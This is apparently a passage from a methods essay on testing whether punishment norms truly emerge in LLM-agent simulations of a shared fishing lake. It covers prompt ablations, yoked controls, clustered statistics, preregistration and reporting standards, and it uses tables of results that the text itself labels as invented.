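- Ten more live societies use the same personas in different seats. No persona mentions fairness or punishment.
- In another ten live societies, the lake refills completely every round. Overfishing then harms nobody, so punishment costs a coin and protects nothing.

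The last check is informative only if agents understand the new rule, so the team has to ask them about it without reminding them of it. *Executable Human Study Programs with Silicon Participants* (Liu, Shang and colleagues, 2026) describes software that can do this by questioning an agent that still has its memories and storing neither the question nor the answer.

The first round provides a further comparison with no extra work, because an agent that punishes then has not yet seen anyone else do it. In another of their games, Liu, Shang and colleagues told agents that they tended to do what people around them were doing. Contributions rose, as contagion would predict, but they were already higher in the first round, before any agent had seen what others gave, so contagion can't have caused that early rise.

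### Invented results

| Selectivity in the last ten rounds (invented) | Live | Yoked | Live minus yoked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 48 | 26 | 22 |
| Neutral | 30 | 12 | 18 |
| Reversed | 20 | 6 | 14 |

A team that had run only the original prompt would have reported 48 points. Replacing the instruction with the line about the weather lowers selectivity by 18 points in live societies and 14 among yoked agents. Replacing live partners with recordings lowers it by 22 points with the original line and 18 with the neutral one. The instruction and live contact strengthen each other slightly, so the split depends on which one the team removes first. Averaging the two orders gives

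instruction: (18 + 14) / 2 = 16 points, or 33% of 48

interaction: (22 + 18) / 2 = 20 points, or 42% of 48

neither: 12 points, or 25% of 48

These percentages depend on the baseline. If the team measured from the reversed prompt instead, the instruction's share would be 50%, interaction's 37.5%, and the remainder 12.5%, even though the agents' behavior was the same. The team should therefore report the effects in points as well as shares. It should also report their uncertainty. If the standard deviation among societies in the same arm is 10 points, the 18-point effect of the instruction in live societies has a 95% confidence interval of about 9 to 27.

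| Check with the neutral line (invented) | Result |
|---|---|
| Live societies in round one | 9 points |
| Simulators | 27 points |
| Shuffled personas | 29 points |
| Refilling lake | 10 points |
| Recognition probe | 90% name a shared-resource dilemma; 60% expect agents to punish over-takers |

The simulators came close to the live societies' 30 points, so the model can predict what the team hopes to see. But the yoked agents, with the same rules and hints, reached only 12 points. The hints alone therefore don't produce the pattern in ordinary play, although replies from live partners might add more hints. The drop to 10 points with the refilling lake suggests that the agents respond to what punishment achieves. Nine points were already present in round one, so a norm that developed during the run can't explain them.

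### Reading the combinations

| Pattern of results | Best explanation |
|---|---|
| Selectivity starts low, rises mainly in live societies with the neutral line, and stays low when the lake refills | Emergence |
| It is high with the original line, near zero with the neutral one, and similar for live and yoked agents | Instruction |
| It is high from round one in every arm, including the refilling lake | Model prior |
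| It starts low and rises as in published experiments, in every arm, even though agents understand that the lake refills | Recall |
| Simulators match both live and yoked agents, and agents punish over-takers mainly with personas for which the probe predicts it | Demand |
| It is low in round one, then equally high for live and yoked agents | Ambiguous: copying the recorded villagers, or the effect of a long history |
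| It is high from round one, and the probe describes the published result | Ambiguous: model prior or recall |
| The original line has an effect only in live societies | Ambiguous: the pattern needs both instruction and interaction |
| It stays high when the lake refills, but agents misunderstand the rule | Ambiguous: recall or confusion |

The invented results fit the first row best. They support the claim that live contact added about 18 points of selectivity without any instruction about whom to punish, but not the use of the 48 points found with the original prompt as a measure of what emerged.

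Even the first row shows only that agents increasingly single out over-takers. A stricter test of a norm is whether agents also punish those who fail to punish offenders. The political scientist Robert Axelrod called this a metanorm, and *Evolution of Cooperation in LLM-Agent Societies* (2025) discusses it for language model agents. The team could register this kind of punishment as a second outcome.

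An average score of 29 shows that the pattern persists when the personas are shuffled, but the team also has to check whether the same persona does most of the punishing in every seat.

### Why each society counts once

Ten societies of 20 agents contain 200 agents, but not 200 independent observations. Agents in one society read one another's messages and fish the same lake, so a quarrel in round three can affect all of them. Statisticians measure this with the within-society correlation *r*, which is 0 if agents in the same society are no more alike than agents from different ones, and 1 if they are identical. With *m* agents in each society, the variance of an average is larger than it would be for independent agents by a factor called the design effect:

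design effect = 1 + (m − 1)r

With 20 agents and a correlation of 0.5, the factor is 1 + 19 × 0.5 = 10.5, so the 200 agents carry about as much information as 19 independent ones. Adding agents to the same societies barely helps:

| Societies | Agents in each | Total agents | Equivalent independent agents (r = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8 | 80 | 17.8 |
| 10 | 20 | 200 | 19.0 |
| 10 | 40 | 400 | 19.5 |
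| 20 | 20 | 400 | 38.1 |

The correlation can be much lower than 0.5. Zheng and colleagues estimated values from −0.079 to 0.129 in their budget discussions. At 0.129, the 200 agents would provide about as much information as 58 independent ones. But nobody knows the value before the study, and a real norm would tend to raise it, because agents in the same village would come to treat offenders alike, and differently from agents in other villages. The safest analysis gives each society one score and compares the scores, matching each live society with its yoked partner in the yoked arm.

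One of Vaid's experiments on cheating had 9,167 agents but only 12 networks. Cheating reached 34% of agents in randomly connected networks and 26% in clustered ones, and Vaid acknowledges that the design had little power to detect such a difference. Ten societies per arm is also fairly small. *Towards Operational Validation of LLM-Agent Social Simulations* (2025) criticizes earlier studies for relying on single runs and uses 30 runs with different random seeds.

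### Registering the plan and reporting the system

Preregistration means publishing or locking the plan before collecting the data. Vaid's protocols are a good model. Before each experiment, Vaid fixed the design, sample size, main outcome, comparisons, analysis code and a range in which each result should fall, and then dated and explained any later changes. The invented team would also preregister its decision table, because otherwise it could be tempted to call an ambiguous pattern emergent after seeing it.

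Researchers can reasonably make some adjustments to a simulation before registering the study. Liu, Shang and colleagues first ran their games without any of the rules they wanted to test. They replaced an instruction to maximize earnings because it left contributions near zero, where no rule could have lowered them further. In another simulation, they found that the software had not carried out some agents' decisions to move house. A fishing team could also use trial runs to check that agents sometimes overfish and that punishments remove coins, and should then discard those runs.

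Agent-based modelers already have a standard for the written description, called ODD (Overview, Design concepts, Details). *VISA* (2026), which proposes a more machine-readable standard, describes ODD's seven elements. The overview covers the model's purpose, its variables and scales, and the order of events. The design concepts are a single element, which includes what the modeler expects to emerge. The details cover the starting state, the input data and the submodels, which contain the rules of behavior.

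A language model agent has no written rule to put under submodels. *ODD+LLM* (Downes, Milletich and Hirst, 2026) therefore adds blocks for the agent's architecture, its persona, the model and its settings, each call to the model, and validation. The record of a call includes the fixed text, how memories appear in the prompt, how the software extracts an action from the reply, and what happens when it can't.

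To show that such details matter, Downes and colleagues rebuilt the two-letter naming game with Claude Sonnet 4.6. In the original prompt, the model predicts a player's choice as an outside observer. With that prompt, the agents settled on M in 7 of 20 runs. When the researchers addressed the model as the player, the agents settled on M in all 20 runs, and they agreed three times as fast. The original paper mentions the observer, but a reader could easily miss it.

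They also reviewed 28 published simulations and found none that fully specified its main call to the model. Of the papers that could be scored on this point, 93% did not report the rate of unreadable replies. Only one person did the scoring, so the exact figures are uncertain. The omission is still serious, because the handling of unreadable replies helped create an apparent convention in SILICA's naming game.

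The team should release the raw replies and every prompt as the model received it, not just a template, because even layout can affect the results. In *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) gave agents the same strategic persona as a paragraph or as a bullet list. Cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma differed between the two formats by 76 percentage points with GPT-5.2 and by about 1 point with DeepSeek-V3.2.

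### A cheaper version

If each agent makes two calls per round, one society needs 20 × 40 × 2 = 1,600 calls. The full design has 80 groups, or 128,000 calls, plus a few for the simulators and probes. A team with less money can keep most of the value by running smaller societies, since eight agents provide nearly as much information as 20 when they are strongly correlated. (The result would then apply to small groups, and group size can change the outcome, as it did in the naming game.)

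 Three societies per arm are too few, because even a perfect separation between two arms gives a two-sided P value of 0.10. Four per arm can reach 0.029 and five can reach 0.008. A reasonable minimum is therefore five societies of eight agents in each of these arms:

- live agents with the original line
- live agents with the neutral line
- yoked agents with the neutral line
- live agents with the neutral line, on a second model

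That takes 20 × 640 = 12,800 calls, a tenth of the full design. The round-one scores require no extra calls, and the recognition probe adds very little. The second model is worth the extra calls because Ye and colleagues found that a change that transforms one model's behavior may do nothing to another's. With five societies per arm, the study will detect only large effects. For an 18-point difference and the same spread as before, the confidence interval would run from about 3 to 33 points.

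Ye and colleagues would match the amount of checking to the claim. A team that only wants to suggest a hypothesis could stop at this minimum. A team that wants to explain why punishment develops also needs the other arms, and one that wants to advise real fisheries would need human data too.

### What the design cannot fix

Recorded villagers don't respond to anything a yoked agent writes or does. Because recorded offenders never take less in response to its punishments, a yoked agent may give up on punishing. Part of the 18-point gap between live and yoked agents could then arise because punishment works on live offenders, and not because agents learned a norm from one another. The team can check whether live offenders take less after being punished. In the public goods game of Liu, Shang and colleagues, players who had just been punished contributed no more in the next round than players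 who hadn't.

Even without the instruction, the agents with the neutral line also still run on a model trained on many accounts of greed, fairness and retaliation, and live contact may only bring out what it learned. The refilling lake test can reveal a rigid script, but not a flexible habit of punishing greed whenever it does harm.
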